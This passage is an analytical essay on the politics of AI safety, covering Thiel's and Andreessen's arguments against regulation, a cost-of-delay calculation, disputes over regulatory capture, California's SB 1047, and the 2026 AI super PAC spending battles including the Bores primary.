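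Thiel also has a theory of how a tyrant could come to rule the world. Around 1900, the novelists Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson imagined an Antichrist who takes over the world, but they gave little explanation of how, which Thiel calls a plot hole. His own explanation is that the tyrant would gain power through people's fear of technology. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Part II*, a 2024 interview, the host quotes Bostrom's claim that dangers such as nuclear weapons and pandemics require "effective global governance". Thiel replies that the secular choice of "one world or none", a slogan from 1946, is somehow the same as the religious choice between Antichrist and Armageddon.

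Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* quotes Thiel as saying in his September 2025 lectures that the Antichrist will come to power "by talking about Armageddon non-stop" and by promising peace and safety. He called Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government to stop science. He seems to mean that they help the Antichrist unwittingly, but he did not always distinguish them from the Antichrist himself. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quotes him describing the modern Antichrist as a Luddite, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

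Thiel then wrote two essays with Sam Wolfe for the religious journal First Things, neither of which mentions Yudkowsky or Bostrom. *Voyages to the End of the World* (November 2025) takes its examples from fiction, such as the comic *Watchmen*, in which a billionaire kills millions of New Yorkers with a fake alien so that frightened superpowers will form a world government. Thiel and Wolfe want Christians to reject both tyranny and annihilation and to hope for a third way, which they do not describe. *The Pope and the Antichrist* (July 2026) is about the late Pope Benedict XVI's belief that the end times had come. It mentions AI once, in a list of "existential dangers" that young people understand and fear. Thiel's attack on people who regulate technology and the climate is mostly in his lectures, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, presents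 this essay as such an attack.

Without the theology, Thiel's argument is serious. Governments that take on powers in an emergency seldom give all of them back, and nobody could emigrate from a bad world government. Bostrom's 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, also contains a real argument for Thiel to oppose. It considers what would happen if somebody discovered a way for almost anyone to destroy a city, and concludes that civilisation might survive only with global governance and constant surveillance of everyone. But Bostrom did not claim that such a discovery exists, and he warned that the same surveillance could make a tyranny permanent.

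Yudkowsky wants a treaty against building superintelligence, which is much less than a world government. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and its signatories still govern themselves. However, a ban on superintelligence would need stronger enforcement, and Yudkowsky has written that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks it. If researchers keep finding ways to train capable models with fewer chips, inspectors will have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. Thiel's worry about world government is therefore a stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a pause of a few years.

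Thiel's argument about concentrated power also applies to companies. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A president or chief executive who owned an AI that could do all their jobs would need far fewer of them. Thiel has partly acknowledged this. In 2018 he said that if cryptocurrency is libertarian, AI is communist, because it helps whoever is at the centre. Yet Palantir, the data-analysis company he co-founded, sells software to armies and police forces. His argument is a reason to limit what governments may do in the name of safety, but not a reason to expect power to be less concentrated if companies develop AI without limits.

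Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, though he does not think the theology is insincere. His better objection is that the argument prevents debate, because nobody can discuss the details of a rule with someone who thinks the people who wrote it serve the Antichrist. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale defends his friend and fellow Palantir co-founder partly by citing Thiel's record of early bets on Facebook and Donald Trump. That record is a reason to hear Thiel out, but it doesn't show whether he is right about treaties.

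In the Bible verse, Paul warns that sudden destruction will come when people are saying "peace and safety". Most interpreters read this as a warning against complacency, so AI safety researchers could also apply it to investors who tell the public not to worry.

### The manifesto and effective accelerationism

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are starting to shrink and resources are limited, he concludes that lasting growth depends on technology. He thinks markets are the best way to produce technology, because knowledge is scattered among millions of people and no central planner can collect it. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic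 because others gain about 50 times as much from it as the innovators do.

Andreessen openly draws on ideas about the singularity. He quotes Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, predicts an "intelligence takeoff", and names Kurzweil among his patron saints. He also defines accelerationism as the deliberate propulsion of technology "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns", although a true law would not need anyone to ensure it. In Kurzweil's books, progress speeds up by itself, and readers need only prepare for it. Andreessen made speeding it up a duty, so people who wanted to slow it down became opponents.

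Nordhaus's figure also weakens Andreessen's argument. By that figure, a company receives a fiftieth of the benefits of its inventions, but it may also bear only a small share of the harm, because bankruptcy limits its losses. Markets punish a company whose product disappoints its customers, but they can't do much about a product that causes a rare and enormous disaster. Andreessen also says he believes in testing ideas and in change at the margin, but people who fear a takeoff are afraid of mistakes that nobody would survive to learn from.

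Two more of Marc Andreessen's "patron saints" are anonymous Twitter accounts that led effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. The movement began online in 2022, and its name mocks effective altruism. Andreessen put "e/acc" in his own Twitter name, according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*. In December 2023, *Forbes* identified the man behind one of the accounts, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and has a chip company called Extropic.

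Verdon and his co-founders start from thermodynamics. Some physicists think that matter driven by a flow of energy tends to arrange itself so that it uses up more of that energy, and that this may help to explain life. The founders extend the idea to markets and AI, and conclude that people should go along with the process towards a "technocapital singularity". Even if the physics is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a process can use up energy very efficiently and still be harmful, as a house fire is.

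These investors took much of their language from the philosopher Nick Land, who saw capitalism and technology as a process that uses human beings and may discard them. The accelerationist movement's founding notes profess no particular loyalty to biological life. Andreessen uses Land's vocabulary but insists that this process works for us. People who call themselves accelerationists may therefore disagree about whether humanity should stay in charge. They also argue, more practically, that many competing AIs would check one another, while strict rules would leave AI to a few companies and the state. This is a fair reply to Yudkowsky's early plan for one AI with nearly absolute power, but it works only if somebody controls the competing AIs.

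### What a year's delay costs

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that a death which AI could have prevented is a form of murder. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a share *s* of those deaths, a delay of *T* years results in 60 million × *s* × *T* preventable deaths. If the delay lowers the chance of extinction by *r*, it saves 8 billion × *r* lives on average. The lives lost and saved are equal when *r* = 0.0075 × *s* × *T*.

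| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a one-year delay | Cut that justifies a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0075 percentage points | 0.075 points |
| 10% | 0.075 points | 0.75 points |
| 100% | 0.75 points | 7.5 points |

The more deaths someone expects AI to prevent, the more a delay must reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. For someone who thinks AI would end all death but accepts the median researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it removes about a seventh of that risk. A ten-year delay never is, because it would have to remove more than the full 5%. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a ten-year delay would need to remove only about a seventh of the risk. Andreessen is therefore right that a delay would mean deaths that AI could have prevented, but he leaves out the extinction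 risk that a delay could remove.

Bostrom had considered a similar problem in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He concluded that, counting everyone who might ever live, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would justify delaying technological development by more than ten million years. He added that someone who cares only about people already alive has much more reason to hurry.

Most of the real disagreement is about how much a delay would improve safety. A pause would not help if researchers wasted it, and it could reduce safety if it let a careless rival catch up. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asks whether anyone seriously wants to slow AI in science and medicine. The 2023 pause letter covered only the most powerful systems, but general models now do scientific work, so pausing them would also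 delay some treatments.

### Competition with China

Accelerationists also argue that if America slows down, China will win. Andreessen writes that technologically weak democracies lose to their autocratic rivals. The effect of a pause on America's position depends on how long it lasts and who joins it. If American companies were eight months ahead, a three-month pause would leave them five months ahead, while a two-year pause would put them far behind. If both countries kept to the pause, neither would lose its position. Which country builds a superintelligence first also matters little if nobody can control it.

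The hard part is checking that the other side has stopped. Inspectors would find large data centres easier to watch than software, and the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles while they were enemies. But nobody has tried such an agreement for AI, and a government that wrongly trusted its rival could lose a great deal.

This argument is hard to reconcile with Thiel's, because a world government that enforces limits on AI isn't close if, as the accelerationists say, China would never accept them. An opponent of AI safety could still consistently fear an agreement that binds only the West, but that would be a much smaller danger than the Antichrist.

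### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

In June 2023 Andreessen accused some AI companies of asking for regulation to keep out competitors. He compared them to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition while sincere Baptists campaigned for it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had worked with Thiel at PayPal, made the same charge in October 2025 as President Trump's adviser on AI. Jack Clark of Anthropic had just published an essay in which he called AI a mysterious creature and said he was deeply afraid of it. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

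Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. It usually works through fixed costs. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that makes $10 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that makes $20 million.

Amodei answered a week later. Anthropic had supported a California law that requires developers to publish their safety plans, and he pointed out that it exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, that the company agreed with much of the administration's AI policy, and that it had given up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

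The exemption is a good but incomplete answer to Sacks. It removes the fixed cost that would have kept small rivals out under that law, but legislators may lower the threshold later, and Anthropic also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, which hold back some of its competitors. A company can believe in a danger and still profit from rules against it. But Sacks's charge is about motives, so it can't show whether the rules are good, and investors in start-ups have motives too. If Anthropic was trying to win over its regulators, it had so far failed with the most important one, who was openly hostile to it.

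### Musk on both sides

Musk doesn't fit either camp. He paid for the safety grants of 2015, helped to start OpenAI and signed the pause letter in March 2023. Earlier that month he had incorporated xAI, which now competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. A six-month pause would have given it time to catch up. Yet in August 2024 he supported a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models, including xAI, to take safety precautions. His support for the bill is better evidence of sincerity than his signature on the letter, because he gained nothing obvious from it.

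When Elon Musk launched xAI, he said the safest AI would be as curious as possible, because it would find humanity more interesting than a world without it. Curiosity is a weak safeguard, since scientists are very curious about mice and still harm them in experiments. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report, which Samuel Marks of Anthropic called reckless. At the Grok 4 launch, Musk said AI would probably be good for humanity, and that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it. He has held throughout that AI is dangerous and that somebody else would handle it worse, the same belief that led him to help start OpenAI.

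### "Doomers" and political camps

From 2023 accelerationists popularised two insults, "decel" for anyone who wanted to slow AI down and "doomer" for anyone who feared it. Journalists soon used "doomer" as an ordinary description, but it conflates how likely a catastrophe is with what to do about it. Hubinger and Yudkowsky both take the danger of extinction seriously, but Hubinger works at Anthropic and Yudkowsky wants such companies to stop. Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* calls Bostrom an "AI doomer", although in 2024 he published a book about how people might live well once AI has solved their practical problems.

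Andreessen's manifesto also lists "existential risk" with "sustainability", "social responsibility" and "tech ethics" as names for a long campaign against technology. This treated AI safety and AI ethics researchers as a single enemy, even though the two groups were attacking each other that year. Thiel similarly pairs Yudkowsky with Thunberg. The pairing fits Yudkowsky poorly, since he once planned to evade any regulation of AI.

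The dispute over AI safety took longer to divide along party lines. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that when the manifesto appeared, Andreessen had influence with Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, and was about to speak at his forum on AI. The following year Andreessen backed Trump. An encyclopaedia article, *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, attributes that move partly to President Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires, which is unrelated to AI's dangers. In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance, whose Senate campaign Thiel had funded, told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

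Investors were only partly responsible for making AI safety a partisan issue. AI safety groups had asked for regulation, which many Republicans dislike on principle, and their largest donor, Moskovitz, also gives heavily to Democrats. But technical questions, such as whether a test can catch a deceptive model, do not depend on political views, and politicians have not divided neatly along party lines over AI safety. In October 2025, the month of Sacks's attack on Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The signatories included Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser.

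## Technology money for and against AI regulation in American politics

People who fear advanced AI first tried to influence American law by paying for experts to advise officials. Since 2025, they and their opponents have also funded election campaigns, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates.

### Experts for Washington

Members of Congress have small staffs and vote on hundreds of subjects, so they welcome free advice from people who understand AI. Open Philanthropy began paying for such expertise well before ChatGPT, giving $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. Its first director, Jason Matheny, later became head of RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biological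 threats.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was also funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the fellows would focus legislators on remote catastrophes and steer them towards rules that suited the leading AI companies. They pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organisation that ran its own programme. Horizon said it did not tell its fellows what to think.

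Politico showed where the fellows worked, which is only weak evidence of what they changed. Fellows can't vote, and offices can ignore their advice. But whoever pays for a fellowship influences which experts are available to advise senators. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others were also supporting AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific society.

The clearest sign of influence is that RAND staff helped draft President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order fifteen months later, on his first day back in office.

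This quiet approach also made people suspicious. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes a former Biden official as saying that the left in Washington thinks effective altruists are "the devil", while Silicon Valley sees them as almost as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. Hinton and Bengio supported it, as did Musk that August. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Andreessen founded with Ben Horowitz, opposed it.

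Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, got many of them and then gave it tentative support, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, even though a small model in a critical system might be more dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

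After the veto, California passed a narrower law on safety plans in 2025, with Anthropic's support, and New York passed the RAISE Act. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg that the industry might never have started its super PAC if Anthropic had not pushed for such laws.

### Two networks

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The next month Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Within months Public First formed to oppose it, led by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. The spending figures and results below come from a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit published after the election.

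| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and his wife Anna | Dario Amodei, AI researchers; Anthropic, but not for elections |
| Main aim | One light federal law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no override unless Congress matches them |
| Party arms | Think Big (Democrats), American Mission (Republicans) | Jobs and Democracy (Democrats), Defending Our Values (Republicans) |
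| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

The networks disagree less than one might expect from their feud. According to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online. They differ most over whether federal law should override state law. A weak federal law that cancelled stronger state laws would leave companies with fewer obligations than they would have without it.

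Other counts of the spending are lower. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a tracker of super PACs' reported spending for or against candidates, and finds $27.9 million on the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation, including some outside Public First's network. Overheads and state races may explain some of the difference between the counts. On either count, the industry's side spent less, although Leading the Future had started with far more money.

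The source of the money Public First spent is harder to identify because its nonprofit, Public First Action, does not have to name its donors. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had ruled out spending the money on election advertisements, which journalists had assumed it would fund. Anthropic (2026) announced that it gave another $20 million in July on the same condition.

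Anthropic's gifts could not pay for election spending, but they raised the amount of other donors' money that Public First Action could spend on it. Under the usual reading of tax rules, a nonprofit of this kind must spend less than half its money on electing candidates. If the group spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it may therefore spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections.

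Voters who saw the advertisements often had no way of knowing that AI was the reason for them. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's network also backed a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite messages about Trump. Crypto companies had used this method in 2024, and the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes Leading the Future as copying it.

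### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's 59%, but Leading the Future gave widely to candidates in safe seats. A hypothetical group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 30% chance can expect 38.8 + 2.4, or about 41 winners out of 48 (85%), even if its spending changes no votes.

Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that Leading the Future promised money for Senate primaries in Louisiana and Oklahoma, two solidly Republican states where the candidates it backed were already the front-runners and had Trump's endorsement.

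The Democrats' sweep in November also affected both scores. Most of the Republicans whom either network had backed in the closest races lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A network could therefore have scored worse just because it backed more Republicans in close races, whatever its views on AI.

Money spent on a sure winner can still be useful, because the donor may want an ally in Congress more than a victory. Such allies are unreliable. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that its donors opposed. But the industry needs fewer allies than its opponents do, because a determined minority can often block or weaken a bill. To become law, a bill has to pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and survive any presidential veto.

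### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, was the main sponsor of the RAISE Act. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, he was the only candidate Leading the Future opposed. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, although Palantir co-founder Lonsdale was one of the network's donors. Groups that wanted AI regulation then defended Bores. He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 with 35% of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39%.

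Reported spending by the AI groups ranges from about $18 million to more than $27 million, mainly because the reports cover different groups and dates.

| Count | Against Bores | For Bores | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | $7.6 million | over $10 million | about $18 million | Spending up to 17 June |
| The Intercept | not separated | not separated | $21.3 million | The two networks |
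| Bloomberg | $8 million | $15 million | $23 million | The two networks, after the November election |
| Transformer | over $8 million | over $19 million | over $27 million | All AI-related super PACs |

The early figures are from *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* itemises the highest total. Jobs and Democracy spent more than $13 million for Bores. Adding the $8 million spent against him gives roughly The Intercept's figure. The rest of the highest total came mostly from a group funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen ($3.3 million) and from DREAM NYC ($2.5 million), whose backers include AI workers and people linked to effective altruism. Bloomberg's figure of $15 million for Public First is unexplained, but it may include spending the network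 reported later.

It is doubtful that Leading the Future's spending caused Bores's defeat. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi was 10% when the network entered the race in November 2025 and 31% the day before the vote. Lasher, the favourite throughout, had the retiring congressman's endorsement and at least $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The network's attacks brought Bores national attention and money, so nobody can separate the harm they did him from the help. The effect of the $19 million spent in support of Bores is just as hard to assess, because much of it arrived late.

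Leading the Future also wanted to frighten other politicians. In 2024 the crypto industry had spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost, and Congress became much friendlier to crypto. This time the threat worked poorly. Lasher also promised to regulate AI, and told the two companies "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that $20 million of the $80 million came in during the ten days around the primary. Brockman, facing protests from OpenAI's employees, backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million. In November, Brown won a Senate seat again, although the crypto industry had spent $64 million to stop him.

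### South Carolina and the general election

Both networks largely withdrew from the general election. Sledge's analysis of federal filings for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and that by 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, 31% of it in competitive races, and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Even if all of Public First's money went to competitive races, those races received about $3.4 million of the $59.2 million total.

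Critics of the industry told Sledge that the networks had discovered how much voters disliked AI. But influence is also cheaper to buy in primaries, because fewer people vote, many candidates are little known, and the winner of the primary in a safe district is almost certain to win the seat.

Leading the Future made one large exception in South Carolina, where its Republican arm and a closely linked new group, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* quotes Carson of Public First as saying the result showed that "being pro-data center can’t help you".

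The race is weak evidence for that. Voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran, and Democrats also took Senate seats in Texas and Kansas. The money arrived when Graham was already in trouble, so it may have gone to her because she was losing. It did not prevent her defeat, but it is much harder to show that it contributed to it.

### Whose interests do the rules serve?

Campaigning has exposed AI safety to the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that would hold back its competitors. Sacks had accused the company of this, and 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes him as adding that it was bringing in regulation "through Blue states like California". Some people in the field are uneasy too. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something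 had gone wrong.

Anthropic (2026) answered, when it made its first donation, that good rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and should cover only the developers of the most powerful models. By July it also wanted the government to be able to slow or block the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe.

Whether AI regulation benefits Anthropic depends on the rule. The company already tests its models and publishes reports on them, so a law requiring both would add little to its work and might burden a rival that does neither. But a regulator with the power to block dangerous models would use it first on whichever company was furthest ahead, which could easily be Anthropic.

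Anthropic's opponents have their own interests, since Andreessen Horowitz has billions of dollars in AI companies and Brockman helps run one. Both may profit if rules stay weak. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats the two sides as a single industry that has given over $180 million to drown out everybody else. This is a fair complaint about elections, but as a guide to policy it omits the important fact that one side was asking for limits on its own products.

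Public First has hurt its case through secrecy. It campaigns for AI companies to be transparent, yet Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that in early 2026 at least $5.5 million of Public First's election money came from donors the group would not name. Leading the Future names the donors to its super PAC but is less open about where the money goes. Its partisan arms have paid more than $30 million to newly created Delaware companies, and Campaign Legal Center has complained to the Federal Election Commission that this hides who did the work. The commission does not have enough members to rule on the complaint.

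### What the public thinks

The public's worry about AI predates both networks by at least two years. The Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 38% the year before. In NBC's 2026 exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The networks' advertisements are unlikely to explain much of the increase in worry after 2023, since many never mentioned AI.

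It is less clear how much this worry affects votes. In the same exit poll, 56% of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. But earlier in the year, AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues compared by the pollster David Shor's firm. Concern grew between the two polls, but the questions also differed. People asked about one issue will often agree that it matters, and they can say the same about prices and the war. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

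Those ballot measures are the best evidence of strong feeling, because they dealt only with data centres. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local votes, but they were not voting about superintelligence. In a Gallup poll, 70% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own area, mostly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. A 2025 survey by the research group Seismic found that existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group.

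### Insiders and crowds

The public agrees with the AI safety field that AI should be regulated, but mostly for other reasons. Many in the field had deliberately avoided popular campaigns because they thought a few well-informed people could achieve more in private. They also thought publicity might start a race to build the AI they feared, as Bostrom's book had helped to do with OpenAI.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, still opposes a mass movement. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could lose both. He also fears that a coalition against everything people dislike about AI would drop its demands about extinction risk, because laws on child safety or data centres are easier to pass. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will write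 AI laws anyway and listen to whoever has voters' support. He thinks experts alone will never match the industry's money.

Protests about superintelligence have drawn few people, which supports McCoy. A march to Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred at most. Leicht's worry about losing control of the message also has some support. In April a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. The suspect had written about existential risk and posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a protest group, which condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted with its new head of public engagement, John Sherman, within about three weeks of hiring him, after recordings emerged of him talking about burning down AI laboratories.

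In 2000 Yudkowsky preferred that politicians hear nothing about the singularity, but he has since turned to public campaigning. In February 2026 he and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of billionaires and one of the most popular politicians on the American left, at MIRI's offices in Berkeley.

Populist groups have also started super PACs. By Gage's count, two of them, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, tried to defeat eleven candidates, and all eleven lost. That record has the same weakness as Leading the Future's, because a group can choose to oppose candidates who are already likely to lose.

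The movement against data centres may nevertheless slow AI more than the insiders have. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs has warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Companies could respond by building abroad or using their existing chips more efficiently. Refusing a data centre also gives a town no say in how a company tests the models it trains elsewhere.
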